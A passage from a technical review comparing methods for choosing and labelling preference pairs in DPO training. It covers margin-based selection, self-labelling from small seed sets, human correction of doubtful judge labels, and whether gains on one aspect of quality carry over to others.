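| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 | 12.05 | 19.06 |
| Constant | 10,000 each | 5,000 each | 13.11 | 19.57 |
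| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 7,500, 5,000, 2,500 | 13.49 | 19.41 |

The numbers of labelled pairs are an inference. The paper gives the total as 30,000 training "instances", but it defines the size of each round as a number of prompts and labels half of the selected pairs, which makes 15,000 labelled pairs. Elsewhere it uses "instances" for the 5,000 labelled pairs in a round, so the wording is inconsistent. The comparison is still fair because all three schedules have the same total under either reading.

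The evidence is too weak to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the decreasing schedule is slightly better than the constant one and much better than the increasing one. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the decreasing schedule leads the constant one by about three prompts when GPT-4 is the judge, but trails it by about one when PairRM is. Even the largest gap, 1.44 points, is only slightly more than the standard error of a single win rate, about 1.2 points.

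The paper gives one figure per schedule and doesn't estimate how much it would vary if the training were repeated. That variation can be larger than the gaps between schedules. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs repeated with three random seeds. Even with GPT-5-mini, a fairly strong judge, the standard deviation of the win rate was between one and five points.

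Labelling more pairs early can improve the first-round policy, which then writes better answers for all the later rounds. But labels from later rounds compare answers closer to those the final policy will give, which is a reason to save some labels for them. An even split is a reasonable default. A team that may stop early under a rule like the one in the previous section should at least not reserve most of its labels for a last round that may never happen.

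### Selecting pairs with a large quality gap

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which pairs to label. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open models of very different sizes. An ensemble of small reward models predicted each answer's quality, and disagreement among them indicated how uncertain each prediction was. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a large language model scored both for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The researchers retrained the ensemble on the results before starting the next batch of prompts. They trained the 8-billion-parameter policy model only on the finished dataset.

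Their two new rules are designed to select pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws a plausible score for each answer from the ensemble and picks the answer with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB uses the ensemble to estimate a range of plausible scores for each answer, then picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's.

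The table shows the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks. Based on the researchers' estimate of the noise, differences of 0.8 points or more are meaningful.

| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average gain with DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 |
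| Large optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30 after judging | 30 | 11.1 |
| Fixed pair of a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 |

Labelling 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the new rules gave better results than labelling 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than choosing at random. Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairs with a large gap in quality give a less noisy signal than pairs of similarly strong answers.

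DRTS added 25.9 points on AlpacaEval and 14.3 on a test of truthfulness, but only about 5 on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Answers from the fixed pair of Qwen models gave the best results with DPO and needed no judge. They did poorly as training data for a reward model and with two alternatives to DPO, probably because they all came from the same two models.

The method reduces labeling but not computation, since 30 models still have to answer every prompt. It also depends on large gaps, and a team that samples eight answers from one policy will find far fewer of them.

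### Filtering pairs after labelling

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also favoured large margins, but they calculated them after labelling. A margin calculated this way is positive if the model used to calculate it scores the chosen answer higher, and negative if it scores the rejected answer higher.

They used two sources of margins. One was Skywork, a strong reward model. The other was the implied reward of a 3-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They converted each margin into a probability that the label was correct, and combined the two probabilities, *a* and *b*:

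$$P = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.99, but if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if neither source gives the label a low probability.

The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on either 2,000 selected pairs or the full dataset. TL;DR is a summarisation dataset, and HH is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

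| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Implied margin strongly positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implied margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implied margin strongly negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Skywork margin strongly positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Skywork margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Skywork margin strongly negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
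| Both sources combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Strongly negative margins were harmful in every case, as we would expect if many of those labels were wrong. Strongly positive margins usually helped, but each source of margins failed on at least one dataset, and combining the sources was more reliable.

Deng and colleagues then applied the filter to three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each, keeping 5,000 pairs per round. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 32.3%, compared with 29.0% when they kept all pairs. The filter reduced training time but not the amount of judging, because it needs every pair to be labelled first. The 25% annotation share therefore refers only to the fraction of labelled pairs used to train the policy.

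Preference pairs can also be filtered by agreement between different aspects of quality. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the 30% of pairs whose labels agreed best with reward models trained on other aspects, and got better results than with the full dataset.

### Why small and large margins can both work

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "margin" for different quantities. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the margin reflects what the policy has learned so far. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, it is a prediction of how far apart a judge would place the two answers, so the same pair can have a small margin by one measure and a large margin by the other.

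The table has four invented pairs. Positive numbers mean a preference for answer A over answer B, and the implied margin already includes β. The last column is the weight DPO gives each pair after the judge labels it.

| Pair | Policy's implied margin | Judge's score gap | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +2.0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0.12 |
| 4 | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0.88 |

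The weight comes from the gradient of the DPO loss. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives it for a simplified model in which each answer has a list of numerical features. If *m* is the implied margin in favour of the chosen answer and δ is the difference between the two answers' features, one training step changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta$$

The weight σ(−*m*) is one half at a margin of zero and falls as the policy becomes more confident in the right answer. The factor δ also matters, because training on two nearly identical answers changes the policy little even at full weight.

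Yang and colleagues' rule would select pairs 1 and 2, and a rule based on the judge's gap would select pairs 1, 3 and 4. Pair 1 is the best one to label because the judge distinguishes its two answers but the policy does not yet.

Before labelling, a team can't tell whether a pair with a large implied margin is like pair 3 or pair 4. If the policy is well calibrated, it is right about 88% of the time when the margin is 2, so most such pairs resemble pair 3 and have little effect. Their average weight would be about 0.21, less than half that of a pair with no margin. After labelling, a team can keep pair 3 and discard pair 4, as Deng and colleagues did. Their good results with large positive margins are therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' poor results with large margins of unknown sign.

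Noise in the judge's verdicts also affects the choice, because a noisy judge will often misorder pair 2 but rarely pair 1. Yang and colleagues treated PairRM's verdicts as the truth, so even a close pair could not have a wrong label when PairRM was the evaluator. Their method also worked with GPT-4 as the evaluator, but a team with a less consistent judge would probably gain less from it. Melikidze and colleagues had a judge that could make mistakes and many mediocre answers to pair with good ones, conditions that favour large gaps.

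These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them in one experiment that varies the type of margin, the time of measurement and the noise.

### When the policy prefers the rejected answer

Pair 4 is harder to deal with because it could be the policy's worst mistake or the judge's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately train on such pairs in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. Their method, DOTA, ranks pairs by log *p*_r − log *p*_c, which is high when the policy gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one.

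The researchers ran three rounds on prompts from the HH dataset and used Skywork's newer reward model to choose between the answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, with computation in units of 10¹⁸ operations. One score is the average over tests with definite answers, and the other is the average over open-ended tests.

| Pairs used in each round | Computing cost | Definite answers (%) | Open-ended (%) |
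|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| 30% with the largest implied margins | 10.9 | 39.6 | 58.3 |
| 30% by Deng and colleagues' method | 11.3 | 41.6 | 60.0 |
| 30% by DOTA, after answering every prompt | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| 30% by DOTA, selecting prompts first | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| All pairs | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |

DOTA matched the results of training on all the data with less than a third of the computation. It first answers a random 3% of prompts and uses the results to group prompts that are likely to produce similar pairs. It then samples a few prompts from each group and returns to groups that score well or that it has rarely tried. It is the only method here that reduces the amount of answer generation as well as judging and training.

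A difference in measures may explain why these results seem to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that pairs with strongly negative margins did serious damage. Deng and colleagues' implied margin comes from a model that has already learned something about the preferences in the dataset, so a strong disagreement with the label suggests an error. DOTA's score uses the raw probability of each answer, and a policy can assign a low probability to a good answer without rating it as worse. The labels in the DOTA experiment also came from a strong reward model and may have contained fewer mistakes, although DOTA still did better when the researchers switched to a weaker reward model.

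The theoretical case for DOTA is weaker than its results. Zhang and colleagues show that all pairs have nearly the same DPO weight when the policy is close to the reference model, then conclude that pairs with higher scores have larger gradients. That does not follow, because the term that remains in the gradient once the weights are equal is not the score.

The score also depends on length, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. If each token lowers the log probability by 0.5, a chosen answer of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 200 give a score of 100, while two answers of equal length give zero. Selecting high scores could therefore favour pairs whose chosen answer is longer and add to a judge's length bias. The gains on tests with definite answers suggest that DOTA does more than favour length, but a team using it should check the answer lengths in the selected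 pairs.

### Whether selection beats random choice

Oh and colleagues tested a method for selecting data in online DPO and found no consistent benefit over random selection. The method first picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implied margins. They tested it on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and the GPT-5 family as judges.

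With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random pairs gave higher win rates than selected pairs for all three policies tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 85.1% and 66.4%. Selection also lengthened each cycle of sampling and training from 9 seconds to 181. Its one clear advantage was stability, as it mostly prevented the severe failures that occurred in some random-selection runs of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B with two of the reward models as judges.

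The title *Random Is Hard to Beat* is broader than the evidence, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, as they acknowledge. That method selects for large unlabelled margins, which Yang and colleagues had already found to be worse than random selection. Selecting for small margins might have done better. Still, the study is a good reason to include a random control of the same size in any test of a selection rule.

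### How gains grow with the share

Most of these studies vary which pairs the policy learns from, but Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, varied only the number of pairs. They combined three public datasets into 67,248 training pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, with three runs for each size. They measured improvement as the percentage of wins against the starting model minus the percentage of losses.

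Improvement generally rose with the share of data used, but it dipped at 60% before recovering. It peaked at 19.1 points and averaged 15.4 over all the subsets, so the smaller shares must already have provided much of the gain. The dip is probably noise, because the three runs differed noticeably and the test, MT-Bench, has only 80 questions.

The variety of the data seemed to matter more than the volume. The largest of the three datasets, with 50,880 training pairs, alone gave an average improvement of only 7.6 points, about half that of the combined data. A team with a fixed number of labels should probably spread them over more kinds of prompt before labelling more pairs per prompt.

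Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give a theoretical account of what additional labels are worth. They measure how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best possible one on the RLHF goal, and prove that with enough labelled pairs, *n*, this gap is at most:

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

*C* is a constant. The matrix *I* describes how much changing the model's parameters in each direction affects its answers, and Σ describes how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction. The dagger marks a form of inverse, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The bound is large when the pairs reveal little about directions that strongly affect the answers. The researchers also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method of learning from the same labels can do much better on average.

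For example, suppose there are two directions with importance 100 and 1, and each pair gives information about only one of them. Splitting the labels equally gives a trace of 100/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 202. Putting ten elevenths of the labels into the more important direction gives 110 + 11 = 121. Reaching the same bound then takes 40% fewer labels.

In tests that labelled 50% and 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs from the HH dataset, the pairs chosen by the selection method produced a better policy than the same number of arbitrary pairs. This supports selection, but it does not show that labelling half of the pool is enough. The theory also assumes that labels vary randomly around the true preference. If the judge has a consistent bias, more labels only bring the policy closer to what the judge prefers.

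### Choosing a share in practice

The right share of candidates to annotate depends on how much the pairs repeat one another and how reliable the judge is. The successful experiments used anything from about 2% to 60%. A team with a cheap judge can test what works in the first round by labeling one pair for every prompt, then comparing separate copies of the policy trained on all the pairs, on the selected half, and on a random half.

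If the selected half does as well as the full set and better than the random half, the team can use the same selection rule in later rounds. With about 500 held-out prompts, the team should expect to detect only large differences. If the three copies perform too similarly to tell apart, random selection is the sensible choice because it needs no extra computation.

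## How few human labels the process needs

Several methods start with a small set of trusted labels, called the seed, and use a model to label everything else. In published studies, the seed is between about 3% and 7% of the usual dataset. However, these studies took the seed labels from existing datasets instead of asking people for new ones, and two of them used labels that didn't come from humans.

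### Labels from the policy's own probabilities

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) began with 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset's 60,000. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these pairs, then ran three more rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts without using the dataset's labels for them.

In every round, the policy generated two answers to each prompt. Much as in DICE, the researchers used no judge prompt. They calculated the log-ratio of the policy's probability for each answer to that of the original fine-tuned model, and marked the answer with the larger log-ratio as chosen.

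Suppose the log-probability of answer A has risen from −162 to −150 since preference training began, and answer B's has risen from −105 to −100. The log-ratios are +12 and +5, so at the study's β of 0.1, the implied probability that A is better is σ(0.7), or 0.67. A is labelled the chosen answer, even though the policy is far more likely to write B. When Kim and colleagues labelled the second round by raw probability instead, the length-controlled win rate was 12.8%, compared with 15.1% for log-ratios.

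Some of these labels will be wrong, so the method softens the ones it trusts least. During training, it finds the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence in the assigned label and changes their soft label from 1 to 0.9. The policy would tend to agree with labels it had just produced, so the confidence comes from an imaginary policy that has moved further in the same direction. For each possible next token, the imaginary policy's score is:

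$$h_{\text{new}} = (1+\lambda)\,h_{\text{policy}} - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

Here *h* is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. With λ at 0.5, a token that scores 3.0 under the policy and 2.0 under the reference model gets a corrected score of 3.5. DPO already computes both scores, so the correction adds almost no computation.

The table compares the final model with the alternatives. The three-round runs all used the same prompts.

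| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, uncorrected (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.6 | 4.7 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback (Zephyr) | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.87 |
| Three rounds, prompted judge | 9.3 | 9.2 | 6.67 |
| Three rounds, PairRM | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.98 |
| Seed, then three self-labelled rounds | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |

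Self-labelling from 2,000 labels beat training on the full dataset of 60,000, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label count. Zephyr learned from a fixed set of other models' answers, while the self-labelled policy had three rounds of fresh ones. PairRM is a fairer comparison because it also labelled fresh answers. The self-labelled policy beat the PairRM-trained policy by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval and matched it on MT-Bench. PairRM had learned from about 500,000 pairs, so matching it with a seed of 2,000 is a good result.

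The prompted judge was weak. It was the same Mistral model, fine-tuned on the seed pairs, which had been rewritten as questions about which answer was more helpful, honest and harmless. A strong outside judge might have done much better.

The noise correction contributed little. Without it, the length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, and a one-point difference is less than the standard error on 805 prompts. Most of the gain came from the self-labelled pairs.

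The policy learned, in part, to write longer answers. Its average answer grew from 901 characters to 1,802 after training on the seed and 2,749 after two self-labelled rounds. The third round raised the uncorrected win rate from 19.9% to 21.1% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 16.2% to 15.4%. On MT-Bench, the mathematics score fell and the coding score hardly changed. The method also improved models less when they had already been trained more. Llama-3-8B-Instruct ended only 0.9 points above its seed-only version, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 ended only 1.1 points above its own.

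Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human, but the labels come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 produced them. So their experiment shows how far a policy can extend a small set of consistent labels from a strong judge. Human labels are usually noisier, so a team would probably need more of them to get the same result.

### The effect of seed size

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seed sizes and two self-labelled rounds. The table lists length-controlled win rates and approximate numbers of labels.

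| Seed | DPO on the seed only (%) | After two self-labelled rounds (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 labels (0.8%) | 7.9 | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 labels (1.7%) | 7.7 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 labels (3.3%) | 9.0 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| 6,000 labels (10%) | 11.4 | 18.5 | 7.2 |

With 500 or 1,000 labels, training on the seed barely improved on the starting model's 7.6%, so the later rounds started from a weaker model. The largest seed gave the best final model, so these results give no reason to stop at 2,000 if more labels are affordable.

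The choice of seed pairs also matters. Three random draws of 2,000 pairs gave results of 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%. The lowest is not far above the single result for 1,000 labels, so the experiment cannot establish a minimum seed size. However, the rise from 10.4% to 18.5% is too large for the choice of pairs to explain.

Kim and colleagues also tried the method with no seed. They started with Mistral's own instruction-tuned model and measured log-ratios against the untuned base model. The win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%, which could easily be due to chance.

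### Training against the worst case

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same seed size, three sets of prompts and kind of labeller (the policy's own log-ratios). It handles label errors differently, using a method based on a game between the policy and an opponent.

The opponent shifts the policy's implied margins for all the labelled pairs by an average of at most ε, choosing the shifts that maximise the DPO loss. The policy then trains against this worst case. Chu and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their method loses at most ε on the training objective, on average, under any shift of that size.

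That guarantee covers few label errors. If every pair has a margin of 0.5, correcting a wrong label changes the margin to −0.5, a shift of 1. With ε at 0.01, the value that worked best, the opponent can therefore reverse only 1% of the labels. A self-labelling policy probably gets many more than 1% wrong.

There is also a problem with the method itself, because training against an unrestricted opponent is the same as ordinary DPO. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is never steeper than 1, so shifting the margins by ε on average can add at most ε to the loss. Chu and colleagues show that an unrestricted opponent adds exactly ε, and adding a constant does not change the gradient.

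The paper approximates the loss curve with about six straight lines, limits the range of the margins and solves for the worst case in groups of 100 pairs. The solution divides each pair among the lines in shares that add up to one. The published algorithm then weights each pair by the sum of its shares, so every weight is one and the update is still ordinary DPO. An optional term that pulls margins towards their shifted values could have a real effect.

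The Mistral model nevertheless reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.4%, compared with Kim and colleagues' 15.4%. With ε at 0, which turns off the worst-case treatment, it still reached 19.8%, so almost half of the lead has another cause. Raising ε to 0.1 also gave 19.8%. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark they used for the main result, which biases the best score upwards. On MT-Bench, the model scored 6.68, below the 6.81 from DPO on the seed data alone. In a separate test of group sizes, the default of 100 gave only 13.7%, and the researchers don't explain the gap.

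Chu and colleagues tried three different seeds of the same size. The length-controlled win rates were similar (22.4%, 23.2% and 23.8%), but average answer lengths ranged from 2,121 to 3,416. Because seed size did not vary, Kim and colleagues' experiment is still the main evidence for using 2,000 labels.

### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a prompted judge instead of the policy's probabilities. GPT-4o labelled every pair according to written criteria, and people were to correct only the labels that were probably wrong. The tests used HH and TL;DR, the dialogue and summarisation datasets from the previous section.

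To find the doubtful labels, the researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4o's verdicts and used it to score the same pairs. They then sorted the pairs by the reward model's margin in favour of GPT-4o's choice, from largest to smallest. On a plot, the margins fall steeply, level off and fall steeply again. The researchers call the end of the first steep drop the elbow and the start of the second the knee.

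Before the elbow, the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, and most labels are right. After the knee, the margins are small or negative, either because the pair has no clear distinguishing feature or because its label contradicts what the reward model learned from the other pairs.

If the margin at the elbow is +2, the method reverses every label with a margin below −2 without human review, because the reward model's margins for these labels are as large as those for the safest labels, but negative. Human annotation starts at −2, called the reflection point.

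The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's more reliable labels. In the early rounds, Xu and colleagues also left out many of the pairs just before the knee. The new reward model produces a new curve and a new batch of doubtful pairs. To save labels, the researchers ran this process on a random quarter of the data, then had the final reward model label the whole dataset.

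On HH, human labels for 6% of the dataset raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of random pairs raised accuracy only about a sixteenth as much on HH and a fifth as much on TL;DR. The process still needed human labels. In a test that started from the cheaper GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH after five rounds was 75.7% without human labels and 87.7% with them.

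Xu and colleagues then used each set of labels to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained policy's answers to those of the same model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | HH (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels | 55.7 | 60.2 |

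Six or seven per cent is still a lot of work, about 9,700 labels for HH and 6,500 for TL;DR. Real annotators might also be less helpful than the experiment suggests. The "human" labels came from the datasets, but 25% of those for HH and 20% of those for TL;DR had been reversed to match the predictions of a reward model trained on all the labels. This removed many labels that would have been hard for another reward model to learn. In practice, people would label the most ambiguous pairs, where they are most likely to disagree with one another.

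### When the supervision is unreliable

All three methods assume that the trusted labels are good. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tests what happens when both the example answers and the comparisons contain many errors.

A small model supervised a larger one. The small model wrote the example answers for fine-tuning, and a classifier built from it chose between the larger model's answers. The labeller was therefore a trained classifier rather than a prompted judge or the policy's own probabilities. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and instruction following that included some unsafe requests.

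Fine-tuning worked fairly well, and the larger model made fewer mistakes than its training examples contained. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse.

On the mathematics task, Ye and colleagues traced this to a trade-off in choosing β. With perfect comparisons, a small β worked best because it let the policy move far enough to unlearn the errors in the examples. With the classifier's comparisons, a small β also let the policy learn the classifier's mistakes, and performance fell. A large β prevented this but kept the policy too close to its flawed starting point.

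Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the example answers. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the new one wins. At most 15% of the examples change per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
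4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model from scratch on the revised examples.

A wrong verdict leaves one bad example in the data rather than directly changing the policy, and starting training from scratch keeps earlier models' mistakes from accumulating in the weights. The method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Replacing examples without the comparisons made the model worse.

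Ye and colleagues also ran two rounds with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. Refinement again did better than DPO, but DPO did improve the model before levelling off. The researchers suspect that comparing answers was still fairly easy under time pressure. This makes the human study weaker evidence against DPO than the simulations.

Refinement does not reduce the number of labels needed, because it requires a comparison for every example it might replace. It also requires three fine-tuning runs per round. Refinement is a way to use many poor labels, while the other methods try to work with a few good ones.

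### What separates success from failure

The methods differ in who labels most of the pairs and where the trusted labels come from.

| Method | Labeller for most pairs | Trusted labels | Origin of the trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Preference Annotation | The policy's own log-ratios | 2,000 | GPT-4 |
| Stackelberg Self-Annotation | The policy's own log-ratios | 2,000 | GPT-4 |
| RLTHF | Prompted GPT-4o, then a reward model | About 9,700 or 6,500 | People, after a reward model reversed 20–25% |
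| Iterative label refinement | A small trained classifier, or hurried people | None | – |

Reliable comparisons probably matter most. In Ye and colleagues' mathematics experiment, DPO improved even the model that had learned from flawed examples, as long as the comparisons were correct. The starting model matters too, because a policy that already behaves well needs smaller changes and can be trained with a larger β.

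The kind of error also matters. Kim and colleagues' correction softens labels where the policy's confidence is low, so a confident mistake keeps nearly its full weight. RLTHF can catch a confident mistake if it contradicts the other labels. But if GPT-4o makes the same mistake on thousands of pairs, the reward model learns it as the rule, and those pairs end up before the elbow, where people check less than 0.1% of the data. Ye and colleagues' classifier came from the same small model as the flawed examples, so it probably shared many of their errors.

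The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Self-labelling has succeeded mostly on AlpacaEval, which measures how much a judge likes an answer, and Kim and colleagues' policy got worse at mathematics. Llama-2 also lost accuracy in the CREAM experiments. But DPO also failed on Ye and colleagues' instruction-following task, so the type of task cannot explain all of the disagreement.

At Lambert's 2026 prices, a strong judge can label all 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts for under $600, while 2,000 human labels would cost at least $2,000. Using the policy's own log-ratios to extend a small seed of human labels therefore makes most sense when no available judge can assess the preference in question, or when the data cannot leave the organisation. Otherwise, a team should probably have the judge label everything and use its human labels to test and correct the judge. Some of those human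 labels should go to randomly chosen pairs, including confident ones, because checking only the pairs where the judge is unsure would miss a consistent bias.

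## Whether gains in one aspect carry over to others

Accurate judge labels can still cover only some of the aspects a team cares about, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and conciseness. Scoring each aspect separately multiplies the number of judge calls. If training on helpfulness also made the policy more truthful, a team could skip the truthfulness calls, but training could also make the policy less truthful, which the team would not notice if it evaluated only helpfulness.

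### How to test for transfer

The most direct test is to train several copies of one model, each on verdicts about a single aspect. All the copies get the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings. An evaluator that took no part in the training then scores every copy on every aspect. The results form a table with one row per training aspect and one column per evaluation aspect. The diagonal cells show whether training improved the targeted aspect, and the other cells show how it affected the other aspects.

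The evaluator should be a different model from the judge, because a judge's errors can look like transfer. Suppose a judge overrates long answers on both helpfulness and truthfulness. Training on its helpfulness verdicts will lengthen the answers, and the same judge will then rate them higher on truthfulness, even if they are no more truthful.

A policy trained on everyday requests may or may not get better at a different kind of task, such as mathematics, even if the judge scores the same aspect throughout. If its mathematics score falls after training, the cause could be the prompts, the aspect being scored or both, so a team should change only one at a time.

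### From everyday requests to other tasks

The self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives evidence on whether gains carry over from one kind of task to another. Its judge scored general quality, and its prompts imitated requests that people had written for a chat assistant. The table gives the model's scores from M1, before any preference training, to M3, after two rounds of DPO. The baseline is the same Llama model trained without the judging examples. GPT-4 graded MT-Bench out of 10. The other tests have fixed answers and are scored in per cent.

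| Test | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: all other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 85.17 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 |
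| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

On MT-Bench, scores rose from M1 to M3 by 0.34 points in maths, code and reasoning and by 0.55 points in the other categories. The gain in maths, code and reasoning was slightly larger as a share of the starting score (9% compared with 6%) but much smaller as a share of the distance to full marks (6% compared with 38%). It could also be partly noise, because those three categories together have only about 30 questions.

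By contrast, most scores on the tests with fixed answers fell. ARC-Challenge dropped by 4.4 points and Natural Questions by 3.6. Four of the five scores fell in both rounds, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the fifth, MMLU, hardly moved. Yuan and colleagues describe these results as roughly similar to the baselines. They suggest that flat or falling scores were likely because the Open Assistant prompts behind the training data had little to do with the skills these tests measure. OpenAI had seen similar losses when it trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and called them an alignment tax.

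In the table, the scores GPT-4 gives for mathematics rise, while the share of correct answers on GSM8K falls. Both can be true because the questions differ, but GPT-4 may also have given credit for clearer or fuller explanations that did not lead to more correct answers.

The largest change in GSM8K score came before any preference training, when adding the examples of judging to the fine-tuning data raised it from 50.7% to 60.3%. Those examples contain written justifications, which may have taught the model to reason before giving a number. This is a single training run, but it suggests that the content of the training text can matter more for transfer than which aspect a judge scores.

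### Four correlated scores in Apertus 1.5

When Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5, the judge in their offline stage scored every answer separately for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Over 6.2 million answers, the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.838 to 0.916. In the online stage, they used helpfulness alone as a substitute for all four.

Part of that correlation comes from pooling many models and prompts, since a strong model tends to score well on every aspect and a hard prompt lowers every score. The team therefore removed both effects on a second dataset, which had 60,829 prompts and answers from 30 models. From each score they subtracted the average for that prompt and the average for that model, then added back the overall average. If an answer scores 4.6, its prompt averages 4.0, its model averages 4.3 and the overall average is 3.5,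 the corrected score is −0.2, which means the answer is slightly worse than expected from that model on that prompt.

The correction lowered the correlations on this dataset from 0.749–0.849 to 0.641–0.748. The corrected range is the better guide for online training, where one policy writes all the answers to a prompt.

The team then tested which aspect worked best as the only score. They had the offline judge rate answers on one aspect at a time and measured how often it preferred the right answer on three public tests of judges. The hard pairs in RM-Bench test whether a judge can ignore an attractive style.

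| Aspect scored | Average corrected correlation with the other three | JudgeBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RM-Bench, hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.701 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 67.9 |
| Honesty | 0.712 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 74.6 |
| Instruction following | 0.690 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 71.5 |
| Truthfulness | 0.677 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 80.4 |

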